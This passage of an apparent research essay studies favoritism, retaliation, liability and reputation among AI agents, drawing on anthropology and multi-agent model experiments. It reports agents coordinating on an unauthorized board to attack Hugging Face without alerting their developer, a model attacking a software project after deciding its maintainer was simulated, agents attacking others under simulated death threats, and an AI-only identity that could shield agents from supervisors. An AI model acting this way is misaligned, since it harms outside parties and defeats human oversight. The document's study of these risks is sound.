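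Chen split eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made separate one-time decisions in which it again divided ten points between two others or, in a second version of the task, could also keep points for itself. Chen ran about 4,400 of these small societies on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

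Favoritism is the points an agent gives to the candidate from its own group minus the points it gives to the other candidate. An agent that keeps 4 points, gives 4 to its own group's candidate and 2 to the other has a favoritism of 2. The label effect is how much favoritism rises when an agent with no history sees the group names. The history effect is how much further it rises when the agent also has the log of the ten rounds.

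| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

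Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a large label effect when giving was free. When giving left agents with less for themselves, the median effect among these models fell from about 6 points to about 2. Past exchanges then mattered more than the label, adding between 3.5 and 8 points on eleven of the fifteen models. Agents also favored strangers who carried their group's label but were not in the log of past exchanges.

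To find out what agents were learning from history, Chen replaced the real log with invented ones. In one, each group favored itself; in another, everyone split the points evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. The table shows agents' favoritism in the costly task after each invented history.

| Model | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other |
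|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.23 | 1.18 | −8.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| o3 | 7.05 | 0.04 | −7.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

Favoritism nearly disappeared after an even-handed history and reversed after a history of generosity to the other group. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. A fixed loyalty to their own side would not have produced these changes. The agents also respond to how individuals have treated them. When the candidate from their own group had always been stingy to them and the outsider generous, eleven of the OpenAI models favored the outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group.

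GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in the live games, where it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it showed strong favoritism after reading an invented history in which each group favored itself. The live games had stayed fair because every agent started with an even split and then saw the others do the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, since it copied generosity toward the other group but mostly did not copy favoritism toward its own. A model can therefore have a built-in tendency not to take sides, although Chen's experiment doesn't show how Opus 5.5 acquired it.

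These findings partly support Dovidio and Gaertner, since agents can evidently redirect their favoritism to a new group. When Chen moved agents to a different group, those running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favored strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. But Chen didn't test what happens when two groups merge, and the invented histories suggest that giving the merged group a new name would do little if agents kept seeing members of the old groups favor their own.

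The effect sizes are uncertain on the weaker models. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect appeared with every wording on the nine stronger models. All the recipients were AI agents, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would divide points between another agent and a person.

### A common goal is not always enough

A shared task may not be enough to create a wider identity. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9 to 25 agents a single goal, such as electing a leader, with no individual rewards. The agents ran on models from up to five families. When they could see which family each belonged to, they split into factions along those lines.

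The split followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them so they no longer matched the models. All 24 experiments with visible labels produced factions, and none of the 12 without labels did. Labeled groups also took 30 percent more rounds on average to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent.

An individual agent lost nothing by siding with its own family in these games, so Chen's results suggest that the factions might be weaker if there were a penalty for doing so. But the whole group did worse when it failed to agree, and that didn't prevent the split. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while the system's operator keeps a record of them. This is simpler than creating a shared identity, and it creates no new outsiders. It can't work where agents need to know whom they are dealing with, for example to hold another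 company's agent to a contract.

### Threats, contact and betrayal

Chen also tested whether an outside enemy unites a group. For five rounds, the other group excluded an agent's group, blamed it and took its points. This had no general effect on favoritism, which rose on GPT-4o and fell on GPT-5.1. When Chen added a neutral third group and let agents give up 3 of their 10 points to change groups, every agent running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or GPT-6 Astra left its group. Most agents that left joined the neutral group. The Swiss cantons could not move away from their neighbors, so they had a stronger reason to stand together. Software agents may lack that reason if they can join another group.

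Another simulation found that a perceived threat did increase hostility. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) placed 25 agents in a virtual town for three simulated days and divided them into two arbitrary groups. They repeatedly told the agents whether the other group threatened their safety and resources, which psychologists call a realistic threat, and whether it threatened their values and traditions, which they call a symbolic threat. The researchers ran the agents on Mistral models because models such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to suppress hostility.

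Realistic threats had about twice the effect of symbolic threats on hostile acts, such as breaking into a discussion to attack the other group verbally. Symbolic threats added almost nothing when agents already believed they were in physical danger. Hateful language didn't lead to more hostile acts later, but in-group favoritism did, and the favoritism lasted from hour to hour.

This result conflicts with Chen's less than it seems to. Abdurahman and colleagues inserted statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" into the agents' memories, which comes close to telling them how to act. Chen's agents had only a record of what the other group had done. The two experiments also measured different things, and an agent can be hostile to outsiders without being more generous to its own group.

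In the virtual town, agents that had more friendly contact in one hour committed fewer hostile acts in the next. The researchers didn't control who met whom, so the less hostile agents may have been the ones that sought contact. Adjusting for each agent's earlier hostility reduced this problem but didn't remove it. When the researchers separated the groups spatially, total hostility fell, as the Swiss study would suggest. But where one group had 80 percent of the agents, most of the remaining hostility came from that group. Boundaries may therefore protect a small group less well than a large one.

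A group can also lose its members' loyalty by mistreating them. Chen had two members of an agent's own group target it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Agents on every model then reported identifying less strongly with their own group than before, and their identification did not recover without help. Chen then tried three remedies: having the offenders apologize, having them return the points, and having the rest of the group publicly reprimand them.

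The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Fifteen rounds later, favoritism toward the agent's own group on GPT-5.6 Terra was 2.3 points if nobody did anything, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. Victims running on stronger models still gave the offenders almost nothing. The reprimand seems to have led victims to distinguish the offenders from the rest of the offenders' group, as Glowacki would expect. Repayment may matter more among people, who need the cattle or blankets they receive, whereas the agents had no use for their points outside the game.

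### A "we" that leaves people out

None of Chen's groups included people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents treated other agents with how they treated a group they believed to be human. The study ran 64 agents on GPT-4o mini, each playing a student at the same school. Each agent chose one of 13 columns, which set how many points two recipients would get. In one version, column 7 gave both recipients 12 points, and each step to the left moved one point from one recipient to the other, so column 1 gave them 18 and 6.

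When both groups were made up of agents and one recipient came from each, the average choice in this version was column 4.17, or about 15 points for the agent's own side and 9 for the other. When both recipients came from the same group, the average was near 7. The favoritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The average was then 6.72, not significantly different from the choices between two members of the same group. Two other versions, in which favoritism reduced the other side's points by more or less, gave the same pattern.

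Wang and colleagues think that models learn a norm of fairness toward people that suppresses the models' usual favoritism. The norm depends on what the models believe, because favoritism returned when they came to think the people were not real. Claude Mythos 5 showed a similar weakness when it justified attacking a software project by concluding that the project's maintainer was simulated.

The experiment used one small, older model, and the agents gained nothing from either choice. Having nothing at stake exaggerated the effect of labels in Chen's experiments, and it may also exaggerate how fairly agents treat people. An agent might be less fair to a person if being fair reduced its chance of finishing a task.

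Agents also appear to give more weight to statements from other AI systems. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked twelve open models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the peers had no group label, 17.4 percent when they were labeled as AI assistants, and 11.8 percent when they were labeled as human. The human and unlabeled rates did not differ significantly, so the models favored AI peers without becoming measurably less likely to follow human ones. Across the kinds of group tested, asking the models to reason before answering removed most of this favoritism.

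In a real incident, AI agents cooperated with each other at the expense of people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 agents organized themselves, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Some risked their own chance of success to help the rest. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI and none that did.

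Some of these agents called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". A forum post, *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, suggests that this identity may have spread through the message board and led agents to put the group's interests first. One reader replied that the agents may only have been trading favors, each pursuing its own goal. Chen's findings suggest a third explanation, that agents copied one another. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its assignment but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." All three explanations could be partly right, and the published messages don't show which matters most.

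If identity did contribute, a shared identity limited to AI agents would be dangerous even if it made them cooperate better with each other, because they would have more reason to protect one another from the people who supervise them. A developer who wanted agents from different companies to get along might tell them that they are all AI systems with a common interest, but this would exclude people from the group. A story that people threaten the agents, for instance by planning to shut them down, could increase the danger, although nobody has tested this.

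A safer "we" would include the agents' users and supervisors. It would still exclude some people, such as a rival company's customers, and agents might treat them as the Xingu peoples treat their "wild" neighbors. Including everyone would solve this problem, but an identity that broad has no outsiders to define it and may have little influence on what agents do. For this reason, the earlier clause against aggression protects people whether or not they belong to the agent's group.

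### Testing an identity that includes people

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an identity shared by agents and people changes what agents do when the choice requires a sacrifice from them. A researcher could test this with a few additions to Chen's task that requires such a sacrifice. The researcher would form societies of four agents and four real people, and pay the people for the points they received. In one condition, nobody would have a group. In another, the agents would form one group and the people the other. In a third, each group would contain two agents and two people. Points that an agent kept would count toward completing its own task.

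Each agent would then divide points among itself and two strangers, at least one of them a person. Some of these people would belong to the agent's group and others would not. In a second choice, closer to real use, the agent would see a fellow agent taking points from a person and could give up some of its own points to report this to a supervisor.

The researcher would also vary the history: some agents would see other agents treat people fairly, and some would see agents favor each other. If identity matters in itself, agents in the mixed groups should give more to people and report more often even with no history. If Chen's account is right, membership should make little difference until agents have seen how their group treats people. Given what Wang and colleagues found, the researcher would need to prove to the agents that the people were real and record which agents doubted it.

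Chen's results on GPT-4.1 mini suggest that the history effect varies between societies with a standard deviation of about 1 point. By a rough calculation, a researcher would then need about 17 societies in each condition, rather than the eight Chen used, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 1 point.

How agents treat people outside the mixed groups would test the pessimistic view. Suppose agents gave members of their own group 2 points more than they gave people in the condition without groups. If they gave outsiders as much as they gave people in that condition, the wider identity would have made them more generous. If they gave outsiders 2 points less, it would only have changed whom they favored.

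## Whether individuals or whole groups answer for a wrong

People who see a stranger mainly as a member of a group may also blame that stranger for what other members did. In *Warless Societies and the Origin of War*, Kelly argues that war began when people started holding a killer's whole group responsible for the killing. He calls the underlying rule social substitutability, meaning that an injured group may retaliate against any member of the offender's group.

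### Kelly's theory

Kelly compares war with the execution of a murderer in a society without courts. In both, armed men plan an attack, often ambush their victim, believe the killing is right and earn their neighbors' respect for it. But an execution party sets out to kill the murderer himself, while a war party is willing to kill his cousin instead. The cousin is easier to ambush because he has done nothing and doesn't expect an attack.

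Who is killed in revenge affects whether the killing stops. When a dead man's relatives kill his murderer, the murderer's own people often accept it, as the Gebusi did after executing a sorcerer. If the relatives kill the murderer's cousin instead, the cousin's family has lost an innocent man and has the same grievance as the first family.

A case among the !Kung of the Kalahari shows how violence can spread without becoming a feud. A party set out to kill a man who had murdered several people. He killed one of the party, and two people from his own camp died in the exchange of poisoned arrows. By Kelly's account, the !Kung don't think such deaths settle the murders, because the murderer is still alive. The conflict ended when a young man with an unrelated quarrel speared the murderer as he slept, and people generally approved.

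Kelly thinks people learn to treat group members as interchangeable from how they organize family life. In what he calls an unsegmented society, people belong to a family and a local camp but no larger group. Camps gain and lose members all year. Even two brothers have different in-laws, so no two people have quite the same relatives. A death deprives particular people of a father or a sister, and nobody thinks of it as an injury to a group.

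In a segmented society, families combine into larger units such as lineages and clans. Marriage is often a deal between groups. One group may give a bride and expect another in return, or the groom's relatives may pool valuables that the bride's relatives then divide. Kelly argues that people who accept one woman in exchange for another already have the idea they need to accept one man's death in return for another's.

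He sets out six steps from inaction to feud:

1. Nobody acts after a killing.
2. People approve if someone kills the killer, but nobody has a duty to do it.
3. Particular relatives, such as a son or brother, have that duty.
4. The whole family has the duty, but only against the killer.
5. Avengers prefer the killer but accept a relative if they can't reach him.
6. Any member of the killer's group will do.

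Kelly worked out this order by comparing different societies, and he did not observe any society going through all six steps.

### The evidence from 25 foraging societies

Kelly tested the theory on 25 societies, drawn from a representative world sample, that lived mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. Other researchers had already coded how often each went to war and whom its avengers could kill.

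| | Unsegmented (8 societies) | Segmented (17 societies) |
|---|---|---|
| War at most about once a generation | 6 | 1 |
| Avengers may kill a relative of the killer | 0 | 8 |

If social organization were unrelated to war, a split at least as uneven as the one in the first row would occur by chance in about one of every 1,000 samples. Kelly also tested two rival explanations, that war becomes more frequent as people settle down and that it becomes more frequent as population density rises. Each fit only seven of the 25 societies, about as many as would be expected by chance.

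The two unsegmented societies with frequent war were the Slave of northwestern Canada and the Andaman Islanders. The Cree, armed with guns from the fur trade, raided the Slave every year and carried off women and children. The Slave fled and did not raid back, so Kelly thinks they would have had no war if others had left them alone. The Andaman Islanders did fight one another. They were more crowded than the other unsegmented peoples, and quarreling groups could not easily move apart on their islands.

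The result is weaker than it looks, because Kelly developed the idea of an unsegmented society while studying Fabbro's peaceful societies. Four of those societies (the !Kung, the Mbuti, the Copper Inuit and the Semang of Malaysia) are among the six unsegmented societies in which he found that war was infrequent. Without those four, war is infrequent in two of four unsegmented societies and one of 17 segmented ones, a split that chance would produce about 8 percent of the time. The figure falls to about 1 percent if the Slave are counted as warless. Glowacki offers another explanation for why the four peoples had little war, which is that the Copper Inuit were isolated and the other three lived among stronger neighbors.

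Kelly's data also give reason to doubt that liability is what matters. In six of the segmented societies, people either left revenge to individuals or allowed it only against the offender. At least five of them still went to war at least twice a generation, about the same proportion as in societies where avengers could kill the offender's relatives. The Tiwi of northern Australia went to war every year, although the coders found no group duty of revenge. Kelly could reply that people who fight over land or captives also treat their enemies as interchangeable, but he defines war as fighting in which people do this, so that reply makes the theory true partly by definition.

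The link with marriage is uncertain too. Marriage payments between families and liability for revenge were both present or both absent in 17 of the 22 societies with usable coded data. But unsegmented societies lack such payments by definition, and the pattern held in only nine of the other 14.

*The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024) defines war more broadly, as any killing of members of one group by a coalition from another. Under that definition, a Gebusi party that killed a sorcerer in a neighboring community would have made war, even if he was its only target, and some of Kelly's warless societies might no longer qualify. Glowacki's definition suits his question of how war evolved in humans and other animals. Kelly's is more useful for choosing a rule of liability, because it separates killings that settle a matter from killings that give someone else a reason for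 revenge.

### When shared liability keeps the peace

If a whole group may suffer for what one member does, the rest have a reason to stop him. This helps to explain why the Daasanach and the Curripaco restrained or punished their own members. Among the Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, a murderer's family abandoned him and did not defend him. Sometimes the victim's relatives let him live but beat him severely, and he owed them presents for the rest of his life.

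Shared liability can therefore prevent some killings and prolong the revenge after others. To compare these effects, suppose for illustration that under individual liability, relatives kill the murderer half the time and nobody avenges him. Each first killing and any revenge for it then total 1.5 deaths on average. Under group liability, suppose that each death has a chance *r* of leading to one more. The average total is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*).

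| Chance that a death leads to another | Average deaths per first killing | Share of first killings the group must prevent to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 25% |
| 80% | 5 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 85% |

Group liability saves lives if relatives can find out what a young man is planning and stop him, and if the injured side seldom kills in return. It leads to more deaths if killers can act in secret or people honor avengers. The effect also depends on what the group owes. A family that gives up cattle may resent it, but it has no new death to avenge, so liability in goods can give a group the same reason to control its members with less risk of a feud.

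### One copy's fault is evidence about the others

Nobody seems to have tested Kelly's theory on AI agents, so applying it to them is inference. The main difference is that a murderer's cousin has his own mind, whereas copies of one AI model run on the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the question of whether to hold all versions of a machine responsible for what one of them did. The usual objection to holding a whole group of people responsible is that the others are innocent, but the other copies of a model may have the same fault and may not have met the situation that triggers it.

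Copies do make very similar mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up. Across the questions, the errors of two copies of one model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. For two different models, the correlation was 0.591. If ρ is the correlation, *N* answers carry as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty answers from copies of one model therefore carried as much information as about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models as much as about 1.7.

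The same problem arises when models act as judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had models decide whether an answer was correct. On the more balanced of their two test sets, ten verdicts from one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. If this holds for disputes between agents, a jury of ten copies of one model would provide less information than two independent jurors.

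Both studies measured mistakes, not harmful acts. To see what a similar correlation would mean for harm, suppose that 1,000 copies meet the same kind of situation and each has a 1 percent chance of acting harmfully.

| | Independent faults | One fault shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of copies that do harm | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no copy does | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all 1,000 do | practically zero | 1% |
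| Chance that a second copy does, once one has | 1% | 100% |

Independent faults cause small harms at a steady rate, while a shared fault causes no harm for long periods and then a disaster. For a correlation ρ between these extremes, the chance in the last row is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the original chance. If *p* is 1 percent and ρ is 0.5, one copy's offense raises the estimated risk from another copy to about 50 percent.

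Shared faults also make agents more expensive to insure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the capital needed to cover nearly all of an agent's recoverable losses. A single agent requires $2,245. In a fleet of 256, each agent requires $153 if the agents are independent, because few of them fail at once, but $782 if they share a base model.

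Suspending the other copies when one does serious harm is therefore more like recalling a car model than killing a murderer's cousin. But copies can behave differently because they have different instructions, tools and memories. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated scenarios, for example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked in some runs but not in others. Unlike a village, investigators can look for the cause by putting fresh copies in the same situation, with and without the offender's instructions and memory. If the copies do harm only with those instructions, the fault probably lies with whoever wrote them.

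Blocking every agent a company runs, including those built on other models, would come closer to Kelly's social substitutability. Left to themselves, Chen's agents penalized only the offending member of a group. That restraint would help prevent feuds, but it could also lead agents to keep trusting copies of the offender that share its fault.

### Agents that can start again under a new name

Reputation and exclusion restrain people because nobody can easily become someone else. A man who moves to another village still has the same face and relatives. But the owner of an AI agent can delete it after it cheats and start another under a new name. Suppose cheating brings in $100 and a ban would cost the owner $500 in lost business. The ban deters cheating only if replacing the agent would cost more than $100. If a new account costs $1 and customers readily accept newcomers, the owner still gains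 $99 by cheating.

New identities are already easy to get. Ruan reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12 percent of which were active during one study. The idle accounts show that agents are easy to create, but not that their owners were avoiding punishment. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, cite a fraud in which one person generated music artificially, streamed it from many fake accounts, and took millions of dollars from Spotify.

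Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of record. The first links an agent or its actions to a person or company, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. At least one human should be able to answer for each agent. The second is a certificate of something about the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use. The third is an identifier for each running copy, which could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates. Without that link, an owner could split a harmful task among several sub-agents so that no single one appeared to do much wrong.

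Other designs try to make the link harder to fake. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that checks the operator's biometric data and treats the agent's program code as its identity, so nobody can secretly substitute another program. Renaming such an agent would hide little. But ordinary updates change the code, so a register would have to connect each version to the previous one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) combines an agent's code with its behavior, a cryptographic identifier and a record of who owns it or delegates tasks to it.

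Identification can harm honest people too. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use identifiers to find valuable targets. They suggest a trusted intermediary that reveals an owner's identity only when necessary. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system in China that withholds identities from businesses and discloses them only to a legally authorized authority. That protects owners from other companies but not from a government that abuses its access.

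Certificates can mislead as well. Chan and colleagues point to TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. A register of agents could fail in the same way if nobody audited the people who ran it.

### Whether the developer, the deployer or the agent should pay

An identifier deters wrongdoing only if someone has something to lose. *The Agent Economy* (2026) sets out three options for liability: the agent's creator or operator pays, an insurer pays and then recovers the money, or the agent forfeits a deposit. It recommends starting with the first and moving gradually toward the other two.

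Making the agent pay has a weakness that lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. As *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains, a party that can't pay for all the damage it causes will ignore any liability beyond its assets. An agent with a $1,000 deposit risks only that amount, whether it causes $2,000 or $2 million in harm. Its owner also has a reason to keep the deposit small and hold other assets elsewhere.

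Courts have so far held companies responsible for their AI systems. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests corporate law as a model for groups of agents, because it makes a firm liable as a single body instead of its individual employees. The firm pays money as a group, and it can change how its agents work. This is closer to a killer's relatives paying compensation in cattle than to a feud.

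Which company should pay probably depends on where the fault comes from. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 1,000 client businesses $5,000 a year in damages, and the model's developer could fix it for $1 million. No single client would spend $1 million to avoid paying $5,000 a year. A developer liable for the full $5 million would fix the flaw, though clients could also press for the fix together or buy from a competitor. If the harm instead comes from one client's instruction to win a contract by any means, that client is better placed to prevent it.

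The legal proposals divide responsibility along similar lines. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that developers can't blame users for failing to intervene if the system's design kept users from seeing what its sub-agents did. *Acting with AI* (2026) would divide fault according to how the person and the AI system worked together. It also argues that missing records are not neutral evidence when the developer or deployer controlled the logging, which gives companies less reason to keep poor records. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a 2026 Colorado law under which courts in certain discrimination cases divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

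Often nobody can separate each party's contribution to a harm. Courts may then use joint and several liability, which lets the injured person recover the full amount from any one of the parties. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) discusses this for multi-agent systems. Joint and several liability is the closest legal parallel to Kelly's rule, since one company may have to pay for what another did. It gives companies a reason to choose careful partners, but it may also drive small, careful firms out of joint projects if they are the only ones with money to lose.

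As of April 2026, no country had a liability framework for autonomous agents, according to *AI Identity* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain whether existing law is adequate, partly because investigators struggle to trace harm to particular design choices.

### How to find out which level deters best

An experiment could compare the options. Researchers would pay people to run competing companies in a simulated market and decide how much to spend on testing their agents. People should make these decisions because liability has to influence whoever controls the agents. In some markets, the only penalty for harm would be the loss of the offending agent. In others, the deployer, the developer, or both jointly would be liable for damages.

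The researchers would also vary whether the agents shared a model and whether owners could replace a banned agent for free. If the reasoning about shared faults is right, developer liability should reduce harm most when agents share a flawed model, and deployer liability should reduce it most when the harm comes from instructions. Shutting down single agents should work badly when owners can replace them for free. If it still works as well as the other rules in that case, identifiers matter less than Chan and colleagues suppose.

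Another set of markets would test Kelly's theory by letting an injured company retaliate against any agent of the offender's company. The researchers should count all the harm, including retaliation against agents that had done nothing wrong, because allowing such retaliation could reduce first offenses but increase the total harm.

Researchers could study real companies by comparing harm in Colorado before and after its law took effect with harm in states that kept their old rules. They couldn't rely on the companies' own reports, since a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to hide it. Independent auditors would have to check a random sample of records in every state.

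## Which human conditions for peace AI agents lack

Legal damages deter a company because it has money to lose. People in small societies have more at stake than money, including their bodies, their relatives and their standing among neighbors they will meet again. An AI agent may have none of these things to lose. How much that matters depends on how much each of them helped keep peace among people, and on whether a developer can supply it or only imitate it.

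### Goods, bodies and relatives

Trade is associated with peace in some comparisons and with war in others, so needing a neighbor's goods is at best a weak guarantee of peace. Grueter distinguishes cooperation driven by scarcity from cooperation driven by opportunity. The inland Hupa of California traded acorns for dried seaweed from the coastal Yurok. Need can bring groups together, but good relations don't always require much of it. People in market societies, who can meet their basic needs more easily, are often more impartial toward strangers, perhaps because these societies have norms for dealing with them.

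AI agents don't need food, but they may need another company's data, computing time or permission to finish a task. A developer can increase this need by dividing access to tools among agents, which makes them actually depend on each other. As with trade among people, the drawback is that each agent then has something worth stealing. The need also ends with the task, whereas a Xingu village will continue to want new pots.

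Fear of injury probably restrained victims more than attackers, because raiders who chose an ambush rarely got hurt. AI agents have no body to injure. Anagnou and Salge (2026) write in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that language models are "not creatures of need" and have no stake in their own continuation. A developer can imitate such a stake, but the results are worrying. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2025 simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, whose prompt told agents that they would die if their energy ran out. Many agents abandoned tasks that required crossing a lethal zone. Under extreme scarcity, agents running on the strongest models attacked others, in some cases at rates above 80 percent.

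In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests that AI systems with physical bodies might find it easier to agree with people on limits to weapons, because both sides could get hurt. The simulation suggests that this could be dangerous, because an agent that acts as if it fears death also has a reason to kill. But this is only one simulation, and the models may have been reproducing survival stories from their training data.

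The evidence on marriage between groups is equivocal, as is the evidence on fostering, a related custom. Andaman Islanders often sent children of nine or ten to foster parents, frequently in a neighboring group. Grueter reports that this strengthened the bond between the two families, but the islanders still fought one another. AI agents have no relatives to send. But family ties between groups also mean that an attacker puts something of its own at risk, and two companies could imitate this effect. Each could leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if its agents attacked the other. The deposits would reproduce the risk of attacking one's in-laws, but not the affection people feel for them.

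### Upbringing and training

The Waorani raised their children as gently as the Semai did, so gentle child-rearing is not enough for peace, though it may still contribute.

Training a model resembles raising a child in that both use examples and approval to shape conduct before the learner acts alone. Anagnou and Salge point out that a treat teaches a dog to sit because the dog already wants food, but a model has no such want, so the developer has to supply the goal along with the reward. Training gives the model what they call an emulated stake, a learned tendency to act as though something mattered. The rewards also stop when the developer releases the model, whereas a child who has learned a norm still lives among people who can praise or scold.

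The most important question for a specification is whether trained values carry over to new situations. The most encouraging evidence comes from *The Memory Curse*, in which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. All the examples came from a game in which players contribute to a common fund. The model then played three other games in which it could see the previous 80 rounds. Cooperation rose from 85 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35 to 100 percent in a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, where two sellers do best if both ask a high price but each gains by undercutting the other, it rose from 17 to 96 percent.

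The result shows that a disposition trained on one task can carry over to others. But the new games resembled the old one, and the model played only against copies of itself, so we don't know how it would respond to a player that cheats. Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their style of reasoning, yet 98 percent of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of its reasons.

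Pierucci and colleagues describe a well-known failure of an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully but ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to go right, which during training looked the same as seeking the coin. A model could similarly learn to avoid only those attacks that a grader would notice. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project shows that some of what a model learns in training can be lost in a long, difficult task, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned this narrower rule.

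A peaceful upbringing doesn't always carry over to new circumstances either, as the Semai who killed under British command show. But developers can study this problem in a way parents can't, by comparing the same model before and after training. In one such comparison that Anagnou and Salge discuss, base models often gave up a correct answer when everyone else in a simulated group gave a wrong one. Later training sharply reduced this in two model families.

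### Feeling in ritual

Peace rituals were among the clearest differences between peace systems and other societies. Part of their effect may be emotional. Grueter reviews evidence that making music and moving in time together can make even large groups of strangers feel closer and cooperate more. Enemy soldiers sang carols together during the unofficial Christmas truce of 1914, but the feeling alone did not end the war, which went on until 1918.

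A ritual also makes an agreement public. Software can do this well, because two agents can sign a record that everyone concerned can read. Nobody knows whether AI agents feel anything, so a ceremony between them may only imitate the emotional part of a ritual. Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may apologize and promise to change without acting differently, so a researcher would have to compare the agents' behavior before and after a ceremony to find out whether it had worked.

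### Memory and reputation

Among people, memory can support peace or prevent it. Peace systems more often had a good shared history than other societies did, but the Waorani remembered whom they had to avenge. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people with too long a record of past moves held grudges and cooperated less.

An AI agent's memory depends on how much of the past its operator shows it. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues had seven models play four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. Agents that saw no past rounds usually cooperated little, and seeing one or two raised cooperation sharply in most cases. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, longer records then lowered cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 percent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds, but in only 21 percent when it saw 80. In the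 other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more.

The main cause was the content of the records. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds with invented records of cooperation, all five models cooperated much more. A verbatim record keeps an old offense as prominent as a new one, whereas people partly forget. Removing old offenses from the record might therefore help, but it would also help cheats. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, 2026) also found that agents interpreted their memories more negatively as the memories grew longer. Cooperation collapsed when the agents had a mix of assigned personalities but largely survived when they had none.

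Reputation matters most between strangers. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied agents that never met the same partner twice. In each encounter, one agent could give up some of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. In some runs, the recipient could then post a public message about the donor. The four reasoning models never gave anything without these messages, and gave between 69 and 100 percent of the time with them. Agents also gave less and less to an agent that always refused to give. When two attackers praised each other and slandered everyone else, agents running on most models still did better than the attackers.

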